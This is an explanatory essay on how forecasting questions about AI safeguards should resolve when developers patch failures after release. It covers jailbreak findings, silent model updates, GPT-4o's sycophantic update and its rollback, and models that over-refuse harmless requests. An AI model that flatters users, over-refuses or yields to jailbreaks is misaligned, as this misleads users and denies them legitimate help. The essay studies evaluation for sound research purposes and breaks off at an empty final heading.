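# Whether a patched AI safeguard should count as a failure: resolution rules for forecasting questions about model behaviour that can change after release

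## How forecasting questions are resolved, and why AI behaviour is hard to pin down

A forecasting question is a question about a future event with written conditions, called *resolution criteria*, for settling the answer. People submit probabilities while the question is open, and later a *resolver*, which can be a person, platform or voting body, applies the criteria and declares the outcome. Most questions on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, are about whether something will happen by a given date, when it will happen, or what value a quantity will have by a given date.

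Some forecasting questions are about AI systems, such as whether a chatbot will help a user write malware, or whether a company's model will keep to the policy the company published for it. These questions are harder to write than they look, because the company can change the product while the question is open. It can *patch* a failure, which means changing the model or something around it after release to stop a behaviour that somebody has discovered. A chatbot that misbehaves on Monday may behave well by Friday, and a Yes-or-No answer can't show that the failure was temporary.

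Who declares the outcome depends on the platform. On Metaculus, only administrators can resolve a question, though the platform appoints a "Resolution Council" of named individuals for a few questions it considers especially important. On Manifold, a prediction market site, the person who created the market resolves it. Manifold's moderators may overturn a resolution that everyone agrees is wrong, but they leave a defensible resolution alone, even if it is poor. So if a Manifold market's criteria don't cover patches, the creator's own view of patches will usually stand.

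The resolver has to choose Yes or No because the scoring requires a single outcome. The Brier score for a Yes-or-No question is (p − o)², where p is the forecaster's probability for Yes and o is 1 if the answer was Yes and 0 if it was No, so lower is better. A forecaster who gives 80% scores 0.04 if the answer is Yes and 0.64 if it is No. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, explains that the Brier score is meant to reward people for reporting the probability they really believe. The same month can't be rerun to see whether 80% was right, so scorers pool many questions, each of which must have a definite answer, and check whether the events a forecaster rated 80% likely happened about 80% of the time.

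### Writing criteria that settle the answer

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* first advises writing criteria that leave the resolver little discretion. Writers should define their terms even at the risk of pedantry, anticipate borderline cases and state how the question would resolve in each, and name a fallback in case a data source stops publishing. They should settle these details before the question opens, because Metaculus strongly discourages changes afterward.

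Moderators use a second list, Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist*, which adds that dates should be absolute and that the headline should be neither stronger nor weaker than the criteria. The headline rule matters a good deal for AI questions. For example, "Will the chatbot's safeguards fail?" is too weak a headline if the criteria count only failures that last a month. Someone who saw a 5% forecast under it would wrongly conclude that the safeguards were expected to hold.

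Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. If two careful forecasters interpret the text in different but reasonable ways, one of them will get a bad score through no fault of their own, and the combined forecast will be less useful. When a question can't fairly be resolved as Yes or No, the platform resolves it as Ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it if the facts are clear but the question is poorly specified. A patched safeguard is a natural candidate for annulment because forecasters may agree on when it failed and when the company fixed it, but still disagree on whether the answer is Yes or No.

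Tetlock's clairvoyance test is a well-known check on a question's wording. A question passes if someone who could see the future, but wouldn't interpret the question, could say definitively whether its criteria were met. Metaculus gives "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as one example of a question that does poorly on this test, because it is unclear how to tell one type of AI goal from another.

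Defining the behaviour more carefully helps with that example, but not with patches. Suppose a writer asks whether a chatbot's safeguards will fail in March, and specifies exactly which outputs count as a failure. The safeguards fail on the 10th, and a patch fixes them on the 14th. The clairvoyant has watched every conversation but still can't answer, because the question doesn't say whether failing for only part of March counts.

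Metaculus requires question writers to state the date or period, and it offers two sample wordings. One resolves as "the value of X on January 1, 2040", and the other resolves as Yes if X happens before that date. The difference is obvious for a quantity like a share price but easy to miss for a behaviour that comes and goes, where the two wordings can lead to opposite answers about the same product.

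*Types of specification problems in forecasting* (Gil, 2021) describes a bet that was hard to resolve because its wording was ambiguous. In 2016, Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether a restaurant would regularly sell a cultured-meat item for under $100 by the end of 2021. As the deadline approached, it was unclear whether "by" and "regularly" referred to the period leading up to the end of 2021 or to any earlier period. They needed an arbiter, who remained uncertain about the decision after making it.

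A question can be clear and still fail to measure what its writer wanted to know. Gil calls such questions misaligned, and one of his examples is a market on how many times the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week. The market subtracted the account's total at the start of the week from its total at the end, so deleting tweets lowered the count. Someone tipped him on a livestream and offered more money if he deleted a bunch of tweets. He did, and several traders made over $10,000. The difference between the two totals was a poor guide to how often he tweeted that week. Similarly, a question about a chatbot's behaviour on March 31 is a poor guide to its behaviour during March.

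### What can change behind one product name

The name of an AI product covers both a model and the system built around it. RUSI's *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026) defines the model as the trained neural network, with its architecture and weights (the numbers that training produces), and the system as the result of integrating that model into something larger. Users deal with the system. Its *safeguards* are all the parts meant to stop unwanted behaviour, and many of them are outside the model.

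*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical set of safeguards for a hypothetical developer. Users first have to pass an identity check, which makes it hard to come back after a ban. A separate program, called an input classifier, rejects harmful requests. The remaining requests go to a model trained to refuse dangerous tasks, and an output classifier then reviews each request and answer together. Repeated suspicious requests lead to a suspension and then a ban. The developer also pays for reports of *jailbreaks*, ways of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and uses them to retrain the model and the classifiers every 24 hours. A jailbreak may therefore stop working within a day, without any announcement.

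Behaviour can change in at least four places: the model's weights, the system prompt (standing instructions that a developer gives the model before any user types anything), filters and account rules. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses a similar division and also counts differences between a company's chatbot and its API, the interface through which programmers call a model. All nine of the API providers it examined offer dated or versioned model names, but only two publish a central table showing which version a general name currently points to, and none lets an outsider match a response to the safety evaluation of the model that produced it. The name "deepseek-chat", for example, has stayed in use since May 2024 while the model behind it has gone through several versions. One rater scored the companies using public documents and ordinary API access, and a co-author audited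 the evidence. The results are therefore good evidence of what companies disclose, but they do not show how often behaviour changes.

Question writers can easily overlook the choice between naming a model and naming a dated snapshot of it. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common mistakes in software that calls language models, contrasts the name "gpt-4o", which can refer to different versions over time, with the dated snapshot "gpt-4o-2024-11-20". A question about "gpt-4o" is about whichever version the company is serving that day. Naming the snapshot fixes the weights but probably not every filter around them, since a company can change a safety classifier without changing the weights, as Abraham and Bucknall point out.

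Two of these layers changed on different days in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, excessively flattering. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison (2025), the company changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce the effect quickly, then began a full return to the previous version on Monday. The product was called GPT-4o throughout. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement that VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) dates to April 29, calls the withdrawn update "last week's".

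### Four dates and four rules

A failure has four dates: when it became possible, when somebody found it, when the public learned of it, and when the developer fixed it. People tend to treat them as one date, which does no harm in simple cases.

A failure often becomes possible on release day, or with the update that introduced the flaw, and may go unnoticed for months. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that outside researchers may discover new ways to draw out capabilities or circumvent safeguards. The date of discovery can also be unclear. In the GPT-4o case, some expert testers had already remarked that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they had not identified the problem. The fix in that case could be dated to either the Sunday of the new prompt or the Monday when the rollback began. The date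 of public disclosure matters because a resolver can normally act only on public information. The gap between a failure and the public learning of it is the *disclosure lag*.

A failure can predate the question. Metaculus once asked whether, before 2026, Facebook would introduce a feature that explains its news feed recommendations. Facebook had already introduced one, but the question writer didn't know, and the question resolved as Ambiguous.

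Suppose a company releases a chatbot on March 1 with a policy against writing phishing emails, but its safeguards have a flaw from the start. On March 10, a researcher becomes the first person to find a prompt that makes the chatbot write a phishing email, and publishes the result the same day. The company patches the flaw on March 14. A forecasting question on whether the chatbot will break the policy opens on March 1 and closes on March 31.

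Under an *ever-achieved rule*, the question resolves Yes if the behaviour occurs at least once before the deadline, whatever happens afterwards. Under a *fixed-date rule*, the question resolves according to what is true on one stated date. An *observation window* is the period in which a failure must occur to count, such as the first 30 days after release. A *persistence threshold* is the minimum time a failure must stay unfixed before it counts.

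| Rule | What has to be true for a Yes | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ever-achieved | The chatbot breaks the policy at least once by March 31 | Yes |
| Fixed-date, March 31 | The hole is open on March 31 | No |
| Fixed-date, March 12 | The hole is open on March 12 | Yes |
| Observation window, 7 days from release | The chatbot breaks the policy between March 1 and March 7 | No |
| Observation window, 30 days from release | The chatbot breaks the policy between March 1 and March 30 | Yes |
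| Persistence threshold, 3 days from discovery | The hole stays open for 3 days after March 10 | Yes |
| Persistence threshold, 7 days from discovery | The hole stays open for 7 days after March 10 | No |
| Persistence threshold, 7 days from release | The hole stays open for 7 days after March 1 | Yes |

The last two rows use the same seven-day threshold and differ only in when the clock starts. The hole was open for 13 days but known for only four days, so a writer who uses "unfixed for a week" needs to specify which of the four dates the week starts from. Unlike the other rules, the observation window mainly limits when a failure can count, so a writer could combine it with a persistence threshold.

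The rule also affects when the question ends. An ever-achieved question can resolve Yes on March 10, while a question about the chatbot's behaviour on March 31 can't resolve until that day. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the platform averages each forecaster's score over the whole scheduled period and counts the time after resolution as zero. Otherwise, when a question can end early only by resolving Yes, forecasters could game it by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts later. On the platform's Baseline score, which compares a forecast with a coin flip, 80% scores +68 on a Yes and −132 on a No. Someone who kept their forecast at 80% from March 1 would therefore finish at about +22 if the ever-achieved question resolved Yes on March 10 (ten days at +68, averaged over 31), and at −132 if the March 31 question resolved No.

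### Capability and compliance

It is hard to use one resolution rule for every question about AI behaviour, mainly because these questions come in two kinds that call for opposite rules.

A capability question is about whether a system can do something, and one demonstration is enough to prove that it can. If a model writes a working phishing email on March 10, that proves the model could write one with the safeguards it had that day. A patch on March 14 may stop users from getting such emails, but it doesn't undo the demonstration. The ever-achieved rule therefore suits capability questions well.

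Compliance describes continuing conduct. A driver who ran one red light in March has broken the law, but if she has stopped at every light since, few people would describe her on March 31 as someone who runs red lights. Whether she complies depends on the period in question and which lapses you are willing to excuse. Under a strict rule, any lapse counts as a failure. For example, a Metaculus question on whether the US unemployment rate would stay above 5% through November 2021 resolved No because the rate dropped below 5% before then. If a question in the same form were about whether the chatbot will keep to its policy through March 31, the answer would be No from March 10 onwards. On the facts given, the answer would be Yes if the question were instead whether the chatbot is keeping to its policy on March 31.

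A jailbreak is evidence on both matters, so people can disagree about what the same one settled. The people who design safeguards don't agree on a standard either. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends turning a usage policy, such as a ban on using the model for malicious cyberattacks, into a requirement that safeguards "must prevent users from being able to" use it that way. Read literally, this requirement is breached if a single user succeeds. Clymer and colleagues defend a looser claim, that expected large-scale harm stays below a threshold for as long as the product is deployed, partly because the developer corrects the deployment within some period of noticing that the risk is rising. They set that period at one month but say the figure is arbitrary. The phishing prompt breaches an AISI-style requirement on March 10. It probably wouldn't refute a claim like Clymer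 and colleagues', since the company fixed the flaw in four days, unless a great deal of phishing went on in the meantime.

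## The view that one confirmed failure settles the question

The simplest argument for the ever-achieved rule is that a patch can't change what has already happened. In the phishing example, the chatbot broke its policy on March 10, and that will still be true on March 31.

Harm can also happen before the fix. Suppose 200 people used the prompt during the four days it worked. Their emails have reached their targets, and some recipients may have handed over passwords. A question that resolves No because the company patched the flaw before the deadline leaves all of this out. The omission would be worse for output like instructions for making a weapon, which people can keep copying after the chatbot stops providing them.

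The rule is also practical because the question can resolve early, when the evidence is easiest to check. A resolver who tries the prompt on March 11 can see that it works, but by March 31 it no longer does, and the resolver would have to rely on the researcher's screenshots or the company's own account.

Under the ever-achieved rule, the developer also can't change the answer by patching the flaw just before a deadline. If the question covered only March 31, a company that had ignored the flaw for weeks could patch it on March 30 and get a No. Under this rule, the company gets a No only by preventing the failure, and whether it would do that is presumably what forecasters were trying to predict.

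### Why one jailbreak might be too many

Some people in AI safety have a more specific reason to count a single failure, which came up in the comments on Manifold's *Will 'jailbreaks' in large language models be solved in principle* (2024). John David Pressman created the market after Davidad, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, said publicly that he expected jailbreaks to be solved by the end of 2024.

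Pressman defined "solved" as having a method that would make it reasonably certain that users couldn't draw dangerous capabilities out of a model offered through an API. He doubted that companies would deploy such a method right away, so he asked only whether it would exist "in principle". The market would resolve Yes if three experts whom Pressman judged to be of Davidad's calibre publicly stated by the end of the year that jailbreaks had been solved in this sense. Davidad's original post didn't count because it was a prediction. In December 2024, the market probability was 4%.

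One trader, Charles Foster, suggested that a company could ban any user who tries to jailbreak its model. The model would still be vulnerable, but users might never elicit its dangerous capabilities in practice. Pressman replied that people in AI safety usually reject such solutions, because a single working jailbreak could get a superintelligent system to give an attacker information that "destroys everything". A ban after the first success would come too late. Pressman said he was "not remotely a fan" of this threat model but thought it reasonable to judge proposed solutions by it, since jailbreaks mattered mostly under that threat model.

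If a single answer from a model could cause a catastrophe, the ever-achieved rule is right for that model, even if the company patches the flaw quickly. But the argument depends on how much damage one answer can do. One phishing email does very little, so what matters is how many the chatbot writes before the company stops it. Even Pressman's market didn't use the ever-achieved rule. A jailbreak in November wouldn't have settled it, because the experts could still have judged that somebody had found a method that would work.

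One commenter complained that some models with a good record against jailbreaks also refused to explain how to grow roses. Foster also proposed that the question shouldn't resolve Yes if a lab stopped jailbreaks by making its model useless, and Pressman agreed that the model had to be one a lab would be willing to deploy.

### Software flaws stay on the record

Software security offers a precedent for keeping a failure on the record after a fix. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program runs an international catalogue of publicly disclosed security flaws, each with its own identifier. Under the program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the organisations that assign identifiers should do so "whether or not a Fix is available" and update the record when a fix appears. They may reject a published record, but the common reasons listed in the rules, such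 as the absence of a vulnerability or a duplicate record, don't include a fix. Even a rejected record stays on the list so that users know it is invalid, according to the US government's National Vulnerability Database.

NVD also keeps flaws in its database after they have been fixed because, according to its *CVE FAQs*, a fixed flaw "still exists in unpatched code". That reason makes sense for a program installed by millions of people, many of whom won't have updated it, but it is less convincing for a chatbot, because the company can replace the faulty version for everyone at once.

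Cloud services are a closer match, and their providers generally used to say nothing about flaws they had fixed themselves unless customers needed to act. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) announced that the company would issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers have nothing to install. The CVE Program now has a tag for flaws in products that exist only as hosted services. So there is a precedent for recording a failure that the developer has already fixed for every user, at least when the failure is critical.

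The precedent gives this view less support on which failures deserve a record. The CVE Program advises against treating a bypass of "inherently imperfect detection" as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. A classifier that screens requests to a chatbot is arguably this kind of detection, in which case a single prompt that gets past it wouldn't normally receive a CVE record.

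A CVE record also gives more information than a Yes resolution. It identifies the flaw and the affected product, and should identify the fixed version. Organisations that are unsure whether something is a vulnerability should assign an identifier anyway. This is sensible for a catalogue, because a doubtful entry does little damage and people can dispute it. A doubtful Yes on a forecasting question, however, gives a bad score to everyone who reasonably expected a No.

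### Having a capability and showing it

The ever-achieved rule is easiest to defend for capabilities, but the question writer still has to decide whether the capability must only exist by the deadline or somebody must also demonstrate it by then. Traders disagreed about this on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market with a deadline at the end of 2025. The Olympiad is an annual contest for school students.

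The market came from a disagreement between two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In February 2022, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky put more than 16% on "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". He chose that wording after noticing that an existing challenge required the AI to be open source before the contest began. He thought this requirement could produce a No even if the capability existed. The market would resolve Yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded.

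The two descriptions can lead to different resolutions. In the Manifold comments, a trader called AdamK argued that a new model's gold-level score on the 2024 problems should count, as long as the model had never seen them, because the capability would then exist and there was no point in waiting for the next contest. Eric Neyman replied that such a model would have been built after the 2024 contest and so wouldn't meet the description. Christiano agreed with Neyman and said he would judge by the 2025 Olympiad alone.

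Christiano later explained that "built before the IMO" meant the software had been written, the computer cluster existed, and somebody had chosen the software and parameters for the attempt. The company couldn't adjust the system after seeing the problems, or make a hundred attempts and report the best. The capability had to exist by mid-July, but the company could announce the result after the contest.

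Christiano thought he would have raised his forecast from 8% to 10% if an AI could attempt the 2025 problems at any time until the end of that year. He would have given a much higher probability if it could attempt any past Olympiad at any time. Part of the difficulty was that solutions soon appear online, so an AI trained later might have read them. Another Manifold trader worried that a company would claim in December to have filtered the solutions out of its training data, and that the market leaned towards Yes because only one of the two judges had to believe the claim.

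In the end, Google and OpenAI both announced experimental models that solved five of the six problems in 2025, which Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) describes as just enough for gold. The market resolved Yes, with Christiano confirming the result. Other markets on the same contest went differently:

- Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) required an AI that at least some people outside the lab could use before the contest. Its creator resolved it No on July 29, since no such model had come close in an independent evaluation.
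- Polymarket, where people bet real money, ran a market on whether any AI would win gold by the end of 2025, but tied the answer to two named prizes. In the latest trades that Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* lists, a Yes share cost a tenth of a cent.

The answers differed because the writers set different conditions for success. What happened to the models afterwards was irrelevant in every case. If Google had withdrawn its model in August, nobody would have said the gold-level result no longer counted.

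The writer of a question about safeguards must likewise choose whether a flaw counts once it exists or only once someone has demonstrated it. Suppose the researcher doesn't discover the phishing prompt until April 5, but can prove that it would have worked on the version the company was running in March. The chatbot could have broken its policy in March, but nobody made it do so. "Will the chatbot write a phishing email by March 31?" therefore resolves No, while "Will it be possible by March 31 to make the chatbot write one?" resolves Yes.

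### When the answer is almost always Yes

The main problem with the ever-achieved rule is that nearly every AI model fails at some point. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that his team at AISI had jailbroken every model it tried, although one took about ten minutes and another, released six months later, took over seven hours. A forecaster asked whether anyone will jailbreak a new model in its first year can answer 99% without knowing anything about the model.

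Such a question is nearly useless. It would resolve Yes for both of those models, even though the second took about 40 times as long to break. Forecasters' scores would also barely distinguish careful forecasters from careless ones, since both would give probabilities close to 100%.

The rule also lets trivial events decide the answer. *Best practices for question writing*, part of a dictionary for AI forecasting, uses the term "spurious resolutions" for resolutions that satisfy a question's wording but miss its point. Its example, adapted from a real question used by Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, is whether an incident will cause loss of human life in the South China Sea by a certain year. The question writer is worried about conflict between countries that claim the sea, but a battleship accidentally running over a fishing boat would also resolve the question Yes.

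Polymarket had a market on whether Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would be out of power, and its criteria included his being "prevented from fulfilling his duties". In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, Scott Alexander asks whether it would count if Khamenei got stuck in an elevator for half an hour and missed a key meeting. Under a literal reading, it might, but he would be back at work the same day and nobody would say that he had lost power. A chatbot that writes one mildly rude message an hour before the company fixes the problem is a similar case.

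Under the ever-achieved rule, one false report can settle a question, just as a trivial event can. Alexander describes a Polymarket question on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, which relied on maps from the Institute for the Study of War, a research organisation. A few hours before resolution, the institute's map falsely showed the town as captured. Polymarket resolved the question Yes, and the supposed advance then disappeared from the map. Anyone who applies the rule to AI failures should therefore require solid confirmation, such as a second person reproducing the failure.

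*Best practices for question writing* also warns about "trivial pathways", where something unrelated to the writer's interest determines the answer. One example is a question about when an AI will play Angry Birds at a superhuman level without built-in knowledge of the game. The writer wants to learn how hard the game's physics is for AI. But few people seem interested in the game's annual competition, so the answer depends mostly on whether anyone with enough money and skill decides to try.

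Jailbreak questions have this problem too. A well-protected model from a famous company may fail during the month because thousands of people attacked it, while a little-known model has no reported failure because nobody tried. The ever-achieved rule would then make the little-known model look safer.

People can deliberately change the outcome of a bet. Alexander recounts how Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of Coinbase, ended an earnings call by reading out words that people had bet he or his colleagues would say. Under the ever-achieved rule, a developer can't turn a confirmed failure into a No by patching it, but a trader who holds Yes shares can spend the month searching for a jailbreak. That might improve security if the trader finds a serious flaw and reports it, but it makes the forecast less useful, because the forecast then partly measures how hard traders are looking.

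### Whether a higher bar repairs the rule

A natural reply is to keep the ever-achieved rule but count only serious failures. This excludes most of the trivial cases. The South China Sea question could require deaths in fighting between two countries' armed forces, and the phishing question could require more than one email. A high threshold also suits Pressman's threat model, which is about failures so serious that fixing them later doesn't help.

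A higher bar doesn't necessarily make the answer uncertain, though. A question could count only universal jailbreaks, which open up a wide range of blocked behaviour, but these were the main subject of Davies's talk, and his team had still broken every model. If the question gives anyone any amount of time to find one, the answer may well still be close to a certain Yes.

Limiting the attacker's effort also helps. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI, a non-profit AI safety group, ran the same attacks on four leading models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cyberattacks. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for two of the models and none for the other two within the scope of the test. If a forecasting question had used that standard, people would have learned something about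 the safeguards from either a Yes or a No.

Using the same attacks on every model also makes the answer less likely to depend on which model people happened to attack, but it narrows the question. FAR.AI points out that its testers held some attacks back and that its headline figures assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. A question based on this test would therefore ask whether a model withstands a particular set of attacks, and withstanding them wouldn't show that the model is safe from every attacker.

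*Best practices for question writing* recommends setting any adjustable threshold where the answer is most uncertain. Its example is a question about when AI could do 100% of jobs. A few odd jobs, such as "underwater basket weaving", might delay that date for uninteresting reasons, so asking about 99.999% could give a very different answer. For safeguards, a threshold that separates good models from bad ones this year may be too easy for all of them next year, so a question writer should look at recent test results before choosing one.

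Even a well-chosen threshold doesn't measure how long a failure lasted. Suppose the phishing question counts only prompts that work on at least three quarters of a fixed list of requests, and the March 10 prompt does. The question resolves Yes whether the company patches the flaw in four days, in four hours or never. That is reasonable if four hours is long enough to do the harm the question's writer cares about. For phishing it probably isn't, yet the question would resolve Yes even if the company fixed the flaw before anyone but the researcher had used it.

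## The view that only behaviour on a fixed date should count

Suppose a school has to decide on March 31 whether its pupils may use the chatbot from the phishing example. The company patched the flaw on March 14, so the known prompt no longer works. The school needs to know how the chatbot behaves now, which it can learn from a question resolved under the fixed-date rule. A question that resolved Yes because of what happened on March 10 isn't much use for that decision.

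The rule disregards old successes as much as old failures, so it doesn't just excuse developers. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, point out that regulators assess a system at the start and then assume the company will keep serving the same model. Businesses that build on another company's model run a similar risk. Chishti and Oyinloye (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, warn that unannounced updates can weaken safety constraints, and propose that these businesses block any update that fails their own tests.

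Repeating the question on set dates also makes results comparable. Under the ever-achieved rule, a chatbot released in January has had five more months to fail than one released in June, so it may look worse only because it is older. Giving both the same test on July 1 makes the difference in age matter much less.

A known date also lets a tester prepare to save every prompt and answer and note which version they used, so the resolver doesn't have to rely on screenshots.

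### Two questions about January 1

In *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1*, RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023) asked Metaculus forecasters the same question about several years. "Open-source" here loosely means that anyone can download the model's weights, and "frontier" usually means among the most capable of its time. The answer was No for 2024 and Yes for 2025, and Metaculus annulled the question for 2026.

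A fixed date suits this subject because an unchanged model can leave the frontier when competitors release better ones. If the rule counted success at any time, one success would have settled the question for every later year.

The reason for the annulment is unclear. Metaculus lists October 21, 2025 as the resolution date, more than two months before January 1, 2026, so the state of AI on that later date can't have been the reason. Metaculus annuls questions it considers poorly specified, so the definition of "frontier" may well have been the problem, but this is a guess.

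The forecasts also suggest that the definition caused trouble. In late December 2024, Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* showed a 15% chance of a Yes for January 1, 2025. The date was only days away, so forecasters could already see nearly every model that would exist by then, but the answer was Yes. A last-minute release might explain this, but forecasters may also have expected a stricter reading of "frontier", which naming a date doesn't clarify.

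The other question, Manifold's *Which LLM Maker will hold the top Safety Score for Spiral-Bench*, is about safety. It resolves to whichever company's model leads a public ranking on January 1, 2027. Spiral-Bench runs 30 simulated chats in which another AI model plays a suggestible user. The tested model is scored from 0 to 100, gaining points for behaviour like pushing back and losing them for behaviour like reinforcing delusions. In May 2026, Anthropic was at 34% and OpenAI at 31%. The other seven answers were all at exactly 5%, which suggests that few people had traded.

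The criteria cover ties (the model listed first wins) and companies missing from the list of answers. But they depend on the score the website shows on January 1, which may come from a test run months earlier. If a company patches its model in December and nobody reruns the benchmark, the patch won't affect the answer. According to the market description, the scoring method may also change before the date, so a company could gain or lose the lead without changing its model.

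A question can get a fresher result by naming the next update. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest* recommends replacing the question of whether Congress' approval rating will be above 40% on December 1, 2026 with one about the first update that the New York Times tracker publishes after that date. The Spiral-Bench market could similarly use the first full set of tests run after January 1 under the current scoring method, with a fallback in case nobody runs one.

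In the market listed on Solflare's *Which companies will have a top-ranked AI model this year?*, the answer for OpenAI resolves Yes if the company has a top-ranked model at any time before January 1, 2027, so leading for a few hours in August might be enough. This means that more than one company's answer can resolve Yes, unlike in Manifold's market.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

People can also misread a careful comparison between two dates. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI offered both versions of each through its API, so the researchers could send them the same prompts. They used eight tasks, and GPT-4's results on four of them show how much its behaviour had changed:

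| Test | What counted | March version | June version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 numbers, half of them prime | Correctly saying whether the number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| 100 sensitive questions | Answering directly | 21% | 5% |
| The same questions with a jailbreak | Answering directly | 78% | 31% |
| 50 coding problems | Code that passes the tests as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same problems, with extra text removed | Code that passes the tests | 52% | 70% |
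| 1,506 opinion-poll questions | Giving an opinion | 97.6% | 22.1% |

The coding results depend heavily on the scoring. The June version put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. With the marks removed, its code did better than the March version's.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) of Princeton University objected to the first version of the study, which had used 500 numbers, all prime. When they tried 500 numbers that weren't prime, they found that the March GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June GPT-4 almost always guessed "not prime". This change looked like a collapse in ability because the original test contained only primes.

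Their broader objection was that Chen and colleagues had found changes in behaviour, which many readers mistook for lost capability. A model gets its capabilities from a long and expensive initial training. Companies regularly do cheaper training afterwards, and this affects which capabilities the model shows in response to a given prompt. A user may therefore need a new prompt to get the same result as before.

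The current version of the study, which the table uses, includes 500 numbers that aren't prime, and the March GPT-4 still does far better than the June version. The two findings are probably compatible. Chen and colleagues picked their non-primes at random between 1,000 and 20,000. More than half of the non-primes in that range are even, and the March version could recognise an even number. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded any number with a factor below 30. So the March version may have got the easy cases right and guessed at the rest. The June version's 51.1% is about what a model would get by answering "not prime" every time.

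This objection matters less for safeguards than for mathematics, because the purpose of a safeguard is to change behaviour. But it limits what a good result can prove. The jailbreak in the study was the most popular one in a large public collection. OpenAI may have made GPT-4 harder to jailbreak in general, or mainly with well-known prompts like that one. A question about one prompt on June 30 could have a different answer from a question about all jailbreaks on the same day.

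The all-prime test also resembles a safety test that contains only harmful requests, on which a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. GPT-4 became much less willing to answer opinion questions over the same months, so some of its apparent gain in safety may have been a general reluctance to answer. Including harmless requests would help a tester distinguish that reluctance from a real gain in safety.

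Two dates are also too few to establish a trend. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT's scores over several months. On a test of recognising emotions in text, the score rose from 24.90% in June to 28.88% in July, then was back down to 25.10% by September. Someone who compared only June and July would have reported an improvement that had almost disappeared by September.

### Changes under the same name

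OpenAI had labelled the March and June models as different versions. A change is harder to notice when the name stays the same, but Chauvin and colleagues found a cheap way to detect one. They send a model the single letter "x", ask for one token (a word or part of a word), and record the probabilities that the model gives to its most likely answers. The probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers compare each day's averages with the next day's and look for an unusually large shift.

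Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 API endpoints, each a particular model served by a particular provider, hourly for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint every 14 months, and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. All but three affected models with downloadable weights, which users might expect to stay the same. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI wouldn't give details.

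This is good evidence that models change without notice, but it doesn't show how often safeguards change. The method can't distinguish new weights from new hardware, and it would probably miss a change to a separate filter if that filter lets the letter "x" through. It also requires the provider to reveal the probabilities, which only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, did. *You've Changed* (2025) describes a method that needs only samples of ordinary text taken at different times, and suggests that developers share the work through community-run "observatories".

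Question writers can use these methods to check whether users are still getting the model that was tested. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that hourly monitoring costs about $0.14 a year per endpoint, so a tester could check every hour and repeat an expensive safety test only after a change. Waiting for the company to announce changes would be less reliable. Abraham and Bucknall found that only two of nine providers flag safety-relevant changes in their release notes.

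### Patching to meet the date

A developer who knows the date can patch a long-ignored flaw the day before and still get a No. If the patch stays in place, the deadline has at least given users a safer product. It would be worse if the company turned on a very strict filter on March 30 and turned it off on April 2, when customers complained, because the No would then describe behaviour that lasted only three days.

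Few companies would bother to do this for a forecasting question, but they might for a well-known safety ranking or a regulator's inspection.

Picking the date at random makes it harder to prepare for it. If the question writer draws the date in advance, they have to keep it secret from the developer and the traders, and everyone has to trust them. If they draw it after the month ends, nobody can leak it, but someone must have tested the chatbot every day so that the chosen day has a result.

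A compromise is to use a public random number each morning to decide whether to run the test that day. With a one-in-ten chance each day, March would have about three tests on average, and the company would get only a few hours' notice. There would be about a 4% chance of no test all month, so the criteria would need a fallback date.

Using several dates also makes the choice of any single day less important. In the original example, the company patched the flaw on March 14. If the tests were on March 3, 10, 17, 24 and 31, the flaw would be open for the first two. A question writer could ask how many of the five tests the chatbot will fail, or whether it will fail more than one. A patch just before the last test could then improve only one of the five results.

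Short failures can still fall between test dates. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, received a modified system prompt on the social network X. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. If a company reverses a change like that within a day or two, monthly tests will usually miss it. A question writer who cares about brief failures should test much more often or use the ever-achieved rule.

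### Fixing the test in advance

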